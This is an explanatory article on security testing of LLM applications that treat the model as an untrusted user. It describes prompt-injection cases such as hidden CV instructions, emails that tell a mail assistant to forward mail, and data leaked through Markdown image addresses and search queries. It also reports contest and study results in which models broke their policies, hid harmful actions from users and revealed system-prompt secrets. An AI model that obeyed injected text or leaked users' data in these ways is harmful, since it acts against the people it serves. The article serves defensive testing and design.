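# Penetration testing of LLM applications with the model treated as an untrusted user

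## What does it mean to treat a language model as an untrusted user?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and writes text in reply. On its own it cannot open a file, look up a customer or send an email. An LLM application is the ordinary code around the model that sends it text, uses what comes back, and often connects it to data sources and tools. Examples include customer-service chatbots, coding assistants, and programs that read a person's mail and draft the answers.

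The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes penetration testing as a method in which assessors "attempt to circumvent or defeat the security features of a system". When the system is an LLM application, the tester has to decide what to assume about the model. One option is to treat it as an untrusted user, a party whose requests the application checks every time because that party may be hostile or mistaken. The tester assumes the model will make the most harmful request it can, and examines how the rest of the software responds.

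Calling users untrusted does not imply that they are malicious or unwelcome. A bank's website treats its customers as untrusted in this sense. It lets them pay bills and read statements, but it checks at every step that the account is theirs.

### The parts of an application, and one request

Most LLM applications have the same few parts. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, and users normally do not see it. User input is what the person types. Retrieved documents are texts the application fetches because they seem relevant to the question. Memory holds earlier conversation and saved notes. Tools are functions the application can run at the model's request, such as a database search. Output is whatever the model writes, and it may go to a person's screen or straight into another program.

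The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of the main security risks in software. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a personal assistant that is given access to someone's mailbox to summarise incoming messages. Suppose the assistant's owner asks which of this morning's messages need an answer.

The owner has already logged in, so the application knows who is asking. The application combines the system prompt, any notes from memory and the question into one text and sends it to the model. If the question requires background, such as the firm's travel policy, a retriever adds it before the application sends the text. The retriever converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, searches an index for passages with similar numbers, and appends those passages to the text. This is called retrieval-augmented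 generation, or RAG.

The messages are not yet in that text, so the model first replies with a tool call, which names a function for listing messages and fills in today's date. So far, the model has only written text. The application's code reads the call, runs the function, and presents the mail server with a credential that the developer or the owner supplied earlier. It then adds the messages to the text and calls the model again. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on LLM systems that use tools, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe a loop of planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state, which runs until the system reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. This example needs only two rounds. In the second, the model writes a summary, the application displays it in the browser, and perhaps a note about the owner's preferences goes into memory.

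In that sequence, the model chose the action, but the application carried it out using its own credential. By the second round, the model's input contained text from strangers alongside the developer's instructions and the owner's question.

### Identity, permission and trust

NIST defines authentication as "verifying the identity of a user, process, or device", often as a condition of access. Authorisation is separate and concerns what that identity may do. One NIST definition is "the granting or denying of access rights to a user, program, or process". An LLM application can get authorisation wrong even when authentication works. The mail server in the example can verify the assistant's credential, but not whether the call began with the owner, a mistake by the model or the author of an email.

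Least privilege limits the damage a model can do. NIST's glossary defines it as restricting users, and "processes acting on behalf of users", to the access they need for their tasks, and a tool in an LLM application fits that description. In OWASP's example, an assistant only has to read mail, but the ready-made plugin its developer picked can also send it. An attacker then sends an email with instructions for the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to them. OWASP suggests using a plugin that can only read mail, or logging in to the mail service with read-only permission. Either one prevents the forwarding even if the model follows the email's instructions. OWASP also suggests requiring the mailbox owner to press "send" on every message, but this only works if the owner reads each message before approving it.

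A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that its builders trust to different degrees. Dehghantanha and Homayoun single out the boundary where outside content enters the model's input and the one where something is about to execute the model's text. At the second, they describe the model as an "untrusted code generator". Their survey also lists the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) and its system prompt among the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system. These two positions are compatible because a model that nobody has tampered with can still write a harmful command if its input leads it to.

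Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against its developer's intent. The term dates from 2022, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The injection is direct when the user types the text and indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads. In David C's example of the indirect kind, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who needs no access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. OWASP (2023), in the release candidate of its first list for LLM applications, said the problem arises because models "do not segregate instructions and external data from each other".

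Direct and indirect prompt injection tend to have different victims. A user who injects directly is attacking the application, and gains access only if the model can reach something the user cannot. In indirect injection, the victim is often the user, because the model follows an outsider's instructions and acts on the user's files and mail under the user's login.

### The confused deputy

Long before language models existed, programs used their privileges on behalf of people who shouldn't have had them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

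Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX, where the statistics file was. The billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

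Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and the compiler would need changing whenever a new one appeared. The code for debugging output was correct when its programmer wrote it and became wrong when the compiler got its licence.

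Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler's running "with authority stemming from two sources". It acted for the user when it wrote debugging output and for the company when it wrote statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority it was using for which file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. A user who wants debugging output in a certain file gives the compiler a capability for that file, so a user with no capability for the billing file cannot direct the output there.

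The same arrangement occurs in LLM applications. OWASP gives the example of a tool that should read only the current user's documents but connects to the document store with a privileged account that can open everyone's. This account plays the same role as the compiler's licence. If a user gets the model to request a colleague's salary letter, the store returns it because the account is authorised to read it. Hardy would have partly approved of OWASP's remedy, which is to carry out each action in the context of the specific user, with the fewest privileges necessary. The store can then refuse the request, just as Tymshare's operating system could once the compiler was able to specify on whose behalf it was acting.

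A model is a worse deputy than the compiler because it chooses both the action and the target based on whatever it has just read, whereas the compiler did one fixed thing with the name it received. David C calls models "inherently confusable". Per-user credentials don't solve every case either. The mailbox owner is entitled to forward their own mail, so a check on the owner's rights would allow the malicious email's request. Only a narrower grant that excludes permission to send mail would stop it.

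### From "any other user" to threat actor

OWASP already gave this advice in two places in its 2023 release candidate. Under prompt injection, it told developers to "treat the LLM as an untrusted user" and to leave final decisions to the human. Under what it then called insecure output handling, it told them to "treat the model as any other user" and to validate the model's responses before they reach backend functions. OWASP reasoned that whoever controls the prompt can influence the output, so an application that passes the output to other software gives its users indirect access to that software.

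A language model's output needs the same care that web developers have long taken with form entries. If a form asks for a surname, a careful developer does not paste the answer into a database command, because eventually someone will type part of a command instead. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* lists the consequences of handling model output carelessly, including text that runs as a command on the server, file paths that lead outside the intended folder, and scripts that run in the reader's browser. For databases, it recommends the usual defence against hostile form entries, the parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and lets outside text fill only the blanks.

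The wording has changed little. OWASP's *LLM02*, from the 2023–24 edition, added "adopting a zero-trust approach", meaning that a request is not trusted just because it comes from inside the system, and the 2025 edition kept the sentence. Read narrowly, though, the sentence is about whether text is safe to pass along, and a well-formed request for another customer's file would pass that check. The 2025 entry on excessive agency addresses this by putting authorisation in the downstream systems "rather than relying on an LLM to decide if an action is allowed".

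Brauchler (2024) took a harder line in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, written in February of that year for the security consultancy NCC Group. Brauchler argued that architects should treat language models as potential threat actors, meaning anyone a design has to defend against, and should deny a model whatever they would deny a threat actor. In the generic application Brauchler starts from, a server holds protected data, and its API answers requests from both the website's front end and a model that receives users' text. Suppose the model's job is to compare financial records, so it can read several customers' data at once. Even if the front end strictly limits each customer to their own records, a customer who can steer the model can use it to reach other customers' records.

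Brauchler concludes that every asset within the model's reach is open to attack. Developers should treat the internal APIs behind a model as if they were public, and put authentication and authorisation on them. Filters and "watchdog" models that monitor the first model are useful as an extra layer, but a determined attacker can get past them. Brauchler thinks existing security practices are enough, provided that designers apply them to the model too. The paper turns the principle into a way of mapping threats called Models-As-Threat-Actors.

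Brauchler also says that architects should restrict the model according to the end user's access controls. When the user is the suspected attacker, this is the same as denying the model what a threat actor would lack. The two rules differ for the mail assistant, because its owner may read everything in the mailbox while the attacker is whoever wrote the email. David C relays a rule for such cases from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email would lose any tool that its owner would not give a stranger. The rule is clear, but it makes the assistant much less useful, since people want a mail assistant partly to answer strangers. Brauchler concedes a similar tradeoff between safety and usefulness. The safest design is a model that only takes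 in a user's text and returns a reply, with no tools or data sources, but Brauchler expected few developers to stay with anything so limited.

The comparison with a user is also imperfect, as OWASP pointed out in 2023. Unlike an ordinary user, a model often sits between the application and the person, so a compromised model can hide or alter what the person sees. It could therefore defeat a safeguard that asks the person to approve an action based on the model's own description of it.

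By 2026 the assumption had become central to OWASP's guidance. In the August 2026 edition, OWASP advises developers to design as if the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Improper output handling, the entry that had included the "any other user" sentence, fell from fifth to last, according to the list in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The new ranking may reflect a shift in concern from the form of the model's text to what the model has the power to do.

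### Fooled, or simply wrong

Steve Wilson, the list's founder, spoke of "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" in the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). These are separate reasons for distrust. A model is fooled when an attacker steers it, but it can also fail without an attacker, because the request was ambiguous or because it made something up. OWASP's entry on excessive agency lists both as triggers and defines the vulnerability without regard to the cause. Brauchler discusses threat actors but also gives an example without one, in which a model that should halt a factory in an emergency may misjudge the danger, so the designer adds an independent check for conditions known to be deadly.

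Many of the same controls work against both attacks and accidents. A document store that refuses requests for other people's files protects them whether the model was tricked or made a mistake. But a low average failure rate is much less reassuring against attacks. Ordinary use determines how often accidents happen, and if they are rare enough, an owner may reasonably accept the risk. An attacker can search for the one phrasing in ten thousand that works and then use it every time.

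Public incident records contain more evidence of model failures than of attacks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners' judgement put prompt injection first in the 2026 ranking, but that it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, while misinformation was among the leading risks by that measure. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clear cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if nobody had tried such attacks. An owner who finds injection far-fetched still has to account for a model that deletes the wrong folder by mistake.

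### Penetration tests, red teams and model evaluations

People use these terms loosely. NIST's definition of *artificial intelligence red-teaming* covers any organised search for weaknesses in an AI system, usually under controlled conditions and with the developers' help, which is broad enough to include most testing. The example of the mail assistant and the malicious email shows how the terms differ.

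In a model evaluation, evaluators run a prepared set of inputs through the model and score its answers, counting a bad answer as a failure. For example, they might hide forwarding instructions in several hundred emails and count how often the model writes the tool call that would forward the owner's mail.

A penetration test covers the whole application, including its data and the systems it connects to, and a failure is a security control that doesn't work. If the model writes the forwarding call and the mail server refuses it, the evaluator records a failure, but the penetration tester records a working control. A model may also resist all of the emails even though the mail server would have forwarded any message to any address. A tester can discover this with a direct tool-call test, which sends crafted tool calls to the application's checks without going through the model. NIST adds that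 most penetration tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any one of them would. An injected email combined with a credential that grants too much access is one example.

According to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Red Teaming*, red teaming began as a military exercise in which one team challenged a defending force's plans. In computer security it tests an organisation as well as its software. The US government control *CA-8 Penetration Testing* contrasts penetration testing, which may be mainly laboratory work, with red team exercises that reflect real-world conditions. For example, a red team might start with only a person's email address and try to get the contents of their mailbox. If it succeeded and the security staff didn't notice, that would count as a failure too. AI developers also use the term for attempts to make a model produce toxic or biased text,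 where the text itself is the failure. A penetration tester would record such text only if it gave access to data or actions that the application should have protected.

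## Why not rely on the model to enforce the rules?

The developer of the mail assistant could try to protect the mailbox without changing the mail server, by telling the model in the system prompt never to forward mail to strangers and by using a second model to scan incoming messages for hidden instructions. Developers call such prompts, filters and second models guardrails. They stop most bad inputs and outputs, but not all. A deterministic control, such as a mail credential that cannot send, is a check in ordinary code or infrastructure that gives the same result whatever the model writes. Guardrails are quicker to add and can account for context that a fixed rule would miss. If they were reliable enough, testers could stop treating the model as an untrusted user.

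### Why the database fix does not carry over

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which a visitor types part of a database command, written in the language SQL, into a web form. Parameterised queries fix the cause of SQL injection, because the database engine handles commands and data differently and never interprets the visitor's text as a command. SQL injection is now rare in websites, although developers adopted safer habits only after a decade of compromises and leaks.

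Developers can't apply that kind of fix to a language model, because it receives the system prompt, the owner's question and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. Applications do label each part as coming from the system, the user or a tool, but *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes these labels as conventions that the model has to learn to respect. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above the user's requests, and the user's requests above text that a tool returns. In David C's view, this training, filters that detect injections, and markers that identify text as data all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

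David C concludes that no product can eliminate the risk of prompt injection, so application owners have to manage it. If the model can call tools, they should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. If they can't tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation, the application may be a poor use for a language model.

This argument explains how the failure can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. A model with no built-in boundary could still learn to tell the owner's instructions from a stranger's so well that nobody ever found an exception. David C allows for this, writing only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Deciding whether to rely on a model today therefore requires measuring how often it fails.

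### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers have published many defences against prompt injection, often reporting attack success rates (the share of attempts that reach their goal) close to zero. They usually measured these rates with a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program not adjusted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve defences with attackers who could adapt.

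Nasr and colleagues used several kinds of attack. In the search attack, a language model suggests variations on a malicious text, and a program tries them on the defended system, scores the results and builds the next round from the best. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacking model also trains on its scores. They gave the automated attacks plenty of computing power and checked the successes by hand. They also ran an online contest for human attackers, with more than 500 participants.

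Two of the twelve defences were tested against jailbreaks, which try to get harmful text out of a model, and the other ten were tested against prompt injections.

| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text with special delimiters | Above 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% success |
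| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Success in every case |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% success |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% success against each |
| PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret | Bypassed in every case |
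| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares the tool calls | 76% success, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign a reported 2%. On a selected subset of the tests, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the human contestants collectively succeeded on every test. Many of the attacks that got past the detectors looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

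The conditions favoured the attackers. For example, when the search attack faced a detector, it received the detector's confidence score after each try, which an outsider would rarely see. The defences also protected models that are now more than a year old. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't rank the defences against one another, because the tests differed. But a drop from near-perfect protection to almost none is too large to dismiss. A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence of how a guardrail will perform against someone who is trying to beat it.

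### Rules and secrets kept in the prompt

Many applications rely on the system prompt alone to state what the model may do. In March and April 2025, the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a public contest to test how well models followed such rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes 44 scenarios, each giving a model simulated tools and a policy to follow. In one, the attacker tried to get a medical assistant to open another patient's records. In another, a shopping assistant had information showing that its user was 14 and was supposed to refuse to buy a gun.

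Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, a little over 3%, and every model broke its rules in every type of scenario. Indirect injection worked much better than direct, succeeding in 27.1% of sessions compared with 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. An application that reads outside content therefore faces the more effective kind of attack, from people who may not have an account.

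Zou and colleagues then tried 4,700 of the strongest attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. With one attack per scenario, each model broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

Ordinary software could enforce both rules in those examples. A records system can check whose file a patient is requesting, and a shop can check a buyer's age before taking payment. The contest simulated the tools, so its results show how often models broke the rules but not how a well-built records system would have handled the request.

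Some developers also store secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in the system prompt. Serpa and colleagues tested whether models can keep such secrets, using 363 models listed by a service that resells access to many developers' models. They gave each model a random 16-character code and an explicit order never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to talk the model into revealing the code. An attack counted as a success only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

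The agent got the code from 296 of the 346 usable models, or about 86%. Another 17 models were unusable for the test. The first technique the agent tried took only one message and worked on 116 models. The agent failed to get the code from 50 models, which included most of the newest ones from the leading developers, such as Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

A model might protect a random code less carefully than something that looked like a bank password, and the test used bare models with no application around them. But in each successful attempt, the model followed a user's request over a direct instruction in the system prompt, and a rule about who may see which file is the same kind of instruction. To protect the secrets themselves, Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, advise developers to treat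 prompts as configuration that an outsider may recover, and to keep secrets out of them as far as possible. A leak does little harm if the prompt contains only general guidance.

### The case for trusting better models

Most of the evidence so far concerns cheap models or models from 2025 or earlier, and the best models have improved a great deal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a new Gray Swan contest, held in late 2025 and limited to indirect injection. To succeed, an attack had to make the model take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also hide it from the user. About 272,000 attempts on 13 models produced 8,648 successes. Success rates ranged from 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios counted in the results.

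The rates have since fallen further. In July 2026, Anthropic published test results for its Claude Opus 5 model. The tests included 1,130 attacks from a later round of Gray Swan's contest, chosen because they worked on many models. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt against Opus 5 and 2.0% of the time with 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5% for the best model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Anthropic has also stopped reporting results on the benchmark that Zou and colleagues built, because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios in Anthropic's test of browsing agents.

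Those 1,130 attacks are a fixed list, which Nasr and colleagues warned against. Anthropic cites that warning and also reports tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its failures. In coding tasks, Shade succeeded on 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5, with both models reasoning before they answered. This is better evidence, although Shade had practised on earlier models for the coding test and so had not adapted fully to the new one.

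Layers of guardrails also make attacks harder. Anthropic adds probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and these cut Shade's success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. Some of its products also have a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking tool calls, so an attack has to get past one check on the way in and another on the way out. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports a similar effect in a ten-day hacking contest with 217 active players. About 98% of them completed the introductory task, which had simple guardrails, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several steps of defence. Stacking filters doesn't stop every attack, since Nasr and colleagues found that theirs still got through combined detectors. But most attackers have neither their skill nor their budget, and a defence that defeats two-thirds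 of keen players will stop many of them.

### When is a low rate low enough?

A success rate of 0.56% poses a greater risk when an attacker can keep trying. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and Anthropic reports that it broke Opus 5 at least once in 13 of them. With the probes on, it still succeeded in 4. Results from older models suggest that the risk can climb steeply with repeated attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

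How often attacks succeed also depends heavily on the setting, so an owner can't assume that a rate measured in one kind of application holds in another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the attacker had broken through by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

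Anthropic considers its tests harsher than real life, because real attackers seldom know the details of the application, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone notices. Dziemian and colleagues likewise call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get one turn with the model. Their contestants could read the conversation in advance and knew which tool call to aim for. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need to refine an attack before it works.

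These are good points about an attacker who has to keep emailing the same mailbox. They are weaker when the attacker can put the text where many agents will read it. Anthropic itself observes that one malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it. The attacker then gets a new attempt each time an agent visits, without having to approach the same target twice. An attacker can also practice on a private account with the same model, where the target's security staff won't see the attempts. Successful attacks often keep working, too. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models where they had first worked, at least half succeeded again. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models.

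The more harm one successful attack could do, the less reassuring a low success rate is. If an injected email makes the assistant file a message in the wrong folder, the owner can move it back, and one such error in several hundred hostile messages is a nuisance. But nobody can recall a confidential file after a stranger has received it, and the owner may never recover a payment, so a low rate offers little comfort for actions like these.

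Deterministic controls also fail, since programmers make mistakes. But a faulty access check gives the same wrong result each time, so a tester can reproduce the fault, a programmer can correct it, and the tester can confirm the repair. A model's resistance to attack is harder to establish, and a new version can lose it. In the test by Serpa and colleagues, GPT-5 did not reveal its secret, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did. A developer may also switch to a cheaper model, and models differ widely in their resistance. *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026 that includes several older and smaller models, reports an average attack success rate of 19.6% as judged by a language model and 15.4% as judged by simple programmed checks. An access check in the mail server works the same way with any model.

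### What may depend on a guardrail

Hardly anyone wants to do without guardrails. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested, but still call detectors "useful—but limited" because they stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. The developers of the strongest models don't claim that training is enough either. Anthropic adds further checks around its own models, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Dziemian and colleagues, a group that includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, call for applications that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from directing it.

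The dispute is over what should be allowed to depend on a guardrail. Someone impressed by the latest results might let Opus 5 both read strangers' emails and send mail, because attacks almost never work. On the evidence so far, that is reasonable if the owner could tolerate an occasional successful attack, but hard to defend if a single success would be a disaster. Some decisions, such as whether the owner would really want to send a particular reply, need judgement that no fixed rule can supply. A guardrail may be the only automatic check available for those decisions, but the owner can still limit the damage by restricting what the assistant can send and to whom.

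The assistant that only summarises mail can use a read-only login, which prevents it from forwarding messages. The system prompt's instruction against forwarding is still worth keeping because it will stop many attacks before they reach the mail server, but security should not depend on it.

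## How do testers map an application's trust boundaries?

A read-only login stops the mail assistant from forwarding messages, but the assistant may have other ways to send text to a stranger. For example, if its summaries can include images from the web, an attacker may be able to hide the contents of a message in an image's address. Testers look for such routes by mapping the application before they attack it. This mapping is part of threat modelling, which Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* describes as a structured way to identify, analyse and prioritise risks early.

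*Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits mapped Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant, when Perplexity hired it to audit the browser before launch. The testers divided the browser into two zones: the user's computer, which held browsing data and login cookies, and Perplexity's servers, which ran the chats. They then treated each of the assistant's tools, such as fetching a page or searching the browsing history, as a path between the zones. This narrowed the browser to a few tools worth attacking. From these paths, the testers suspected that an outsider's web page could get the assistant to fetch private data from a site where the user was logged in, and they confirmed it by extracting a user's email from Gmail. Trail of Bits didn't run a comparison audit without the map, so the case doesn't measure how much the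 map helped.

### Drawing the data flows

A data-flow diagram shows an application's components as boxes and the data moving between them as arrows. Brauchler recommends that testers get the developers' help with it rather than work it out from the outside by trial and error, because models respond slowly and inconsistently and blind testing wastes a lot of time. The most useful documents show which systems feed the model, which systems use its output, and what format the data should have.

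Documentation often describes a simpler system than the one that is running. Microsoft advises testers to map the running system, including how the application assembles the model's input from prompts, memory and other sources. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* adds to the map the points where a person has to approve something. A tester can check the map by capturing the full input for a few real requests and tracing each piece of text to a source on it. Text that can't be traced comes from a source missing from the map.

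GTKlondike's *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, written for the AI Village, a community of AI security specialists, works through a simple diagram of an LLM application. The diagram has four boxes: outside sources of text (including users), the model, the functions the application can run, and private data. Trust boundaries separate the model from each of the other three.

In GTKlondike's diagram, the boundary between the model and the outside world applies in both directions. The model's replies to the user need their own check because an outsider may have steered them, even if the user asked the question.

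GTKlondike then examines each boundary using STRIDE, a standard list of six kinds of threat: spoofing (using someone else's identity), tampering, repudiation (acting without leaving a trace), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For each kind of threat, the tester notes the strengths and weaknesses of the components on either side of the boundary. GTKlondike found seven weaknesses this way, including private data stores that don't check the model's requests.

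GTKlondike also writes down assumptions, such as leaving ordinary web flaws and denial of service out of scope. This is good practice because readers can see what nobody examined. Another assumption is that text returned by the application's own functions comes only from internal channels. This is risky because in many applications outsiders can write to data that looks internal.

### Sources, sinks, writers and identities

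The tester next lists every source (anything that feeds text to the model) and every sink (anything that uses the model's output). Short fields are easy to overlook as sources. Brauchler describes an application that joins a customer's username, account description and balance into one text, with a line break after each. A customer who can insert a line break in the description could add a false balance below it, and the model might use that instead of the real balance.

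Beside each source, the tester writes down who can put text there, which is often a larger group than the people who can read it. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* gives the example of a RAG index that includes a user's email, where anyone who can email the user can add text to the index. The list should also include people who could gain access improperly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count insiders, attackers who tamper with a plugin, and attackers who take over an outside service the application relies on.

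Sinks include the screen where users read the model's answers. Many applications format these answers with Markdown, a plain-text notation that allows links and images. When an answer includes an image, the reader's browser requests it from the server named in the image's address. If an attacker gets the model to put private text in the address of an image on the attacker's server, the text appears in that server's log without the reader clicking anything.

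Tools with narrow purposes can be sinks too. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes leaking data through Google Search. The testers had the assistant search for the stolen data together with very rare terms, and anyone can set up a website to monitor searches for such terms. A tester who lists only the tools that send messages would miss this sink.

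Finally, the tester marks the identity each tool runs under, such as the current user's login or a service account that belongs to the application. The tester notes what that identity can do and whether the model or ordinary code chooses the target of each action. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* uses the example of a function that deletes users. The function should run with the current user's session token, the credential a website gives a browser after login. Ordinary code should add the token so that the model never handles it. When a user changes their own account, the code should also look up the user's ID instead of accepting one from the model.

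The identity that copies data into an application also matters. NVIDIA's red team often found that developers had filled a RAG index using an account with too much access, and that the index had not kept the original restrictions on who could read each document. Testers record on the map the permissions each identity is supposed to have, then run access tests to check whether the application enforces them.

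### The least trusted input

Once the tester has identified who writes the text each model reads, NCC Group's rule is to trust the model only as much as the least trusted of those writers. NCC Group's example combines a fixed prompt from the developer, a question from the user and public product reviews. If a developer has trust level 3, a user 2 and an anonymous reviewer 0, the model's level is min(3, 2, 0) = 0, and adding text from more trusted writers doesn't raise it.

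A single scale of trust is a simplification, because two people can each have rights that the other lacks. For example, a customer can change their own delivery address, and a warehouse employee can see stock levels. A model that has read text from both should have only the rights they share.

The model's trust level also changes during a conversation. A user normally keeps the same rights for a whole session, but the model's level drops as soon as the application adds a stranger's text to its input, so the tester has to work out the level separately for each call to the model. David C relays a rule that follows the same logic, which lowers a model's privileges to those of the party whose information it is processing.

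This is deliberately pessimistic, because the map is meant to show what a single successful injection would allow, however rare. In practice, though, most useful assistants read something a stranger wrote, so nearly all of them end up at the lowest level, and the tester learns that harm is possible but not where it could occur.

### Three ways to find harmful routes

In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler (2025) presented three methods for finding those places. They draw on NCC Group's experience with dozens of AI applications, which Brauchler offers as evidence that the methods work, rather than a measured comparison.

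In trust-flow tracking, the tester picks some text that an attacker controls and follows it through every component it reaches. Suppose a user asks for a summary of product reviews, and an attacker has posted a review telling the model to include a malicious instruction in its summary. The application saves the summary in the conversation history. When the user later asks to buy something, the model that handles purchases receives the instruction from that history, even though it never received the review. The tester also distrusts the verdict of a second model that screens text for attacks, because that model has processed the attacker's text too.

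Untrusted text stops spreading when ordinary code reduces it to something that can't carry instructions. In *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, Brauchler describes a model that reads a product description and suggests how many units to buy. If the code accepts only a whole number, a malicious description can at worst produce a wrong quantity. But if the number is an amount of money, a wrong number may be all the attacker wants, so the tester still has to follow it to the sink.

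Dehghantanha and Homayoun draw such routes as a graph. They label each arrow with the attacker's technique and the conditions it requires, and mark where a defence could block a route.

NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* describes a similar method called taint tracing and explains when it becomes difficult. A tester can list every path if the application follows a fixed sequence of steps or branches only at set points. But if the model can call tools in any order and repeat them, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. Five tools and ten steps allow 5¹⁰ sequences, or nearly 10 million. For these applications, recording which sinks each source can reach, whatever the path, is more practical.

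Brauchler's source/sink matrix is a table of this kind, with a column for each source and a row for each sink. Each cell lists the harm that could follow if someone used that source to control that sink. In Brauchler's sample matrix, account descriptions combined with a Markdown display give "conversation exfiltration", meaning that whoever wrote a description could extract someone else's conversation. The user's own profile combined with the same display gives "N/A", presumably because users would only be leaking their own conversations. But the profile combined with a tool that changes internal settings gives "excessive agency", since users shouldn't be able to change those settings. As CSO reports, the aim is to find routes to sinks the attacker doesn't already have access to. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes using the same kind of analysis for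 ChatGPT.

Each cell covers one source and one sink, so a tester who reads the cells separately can miss attacks that combine several. Trail of Bits shows how such attacks work in browsers with AI assistants. If outside text can enter the chat, an attacker can mislead the user. If the assistant can also make web requests, the attacker can steal the chat. If it can also read sites where the user is logged in, the attacker can steal data from those accounts.

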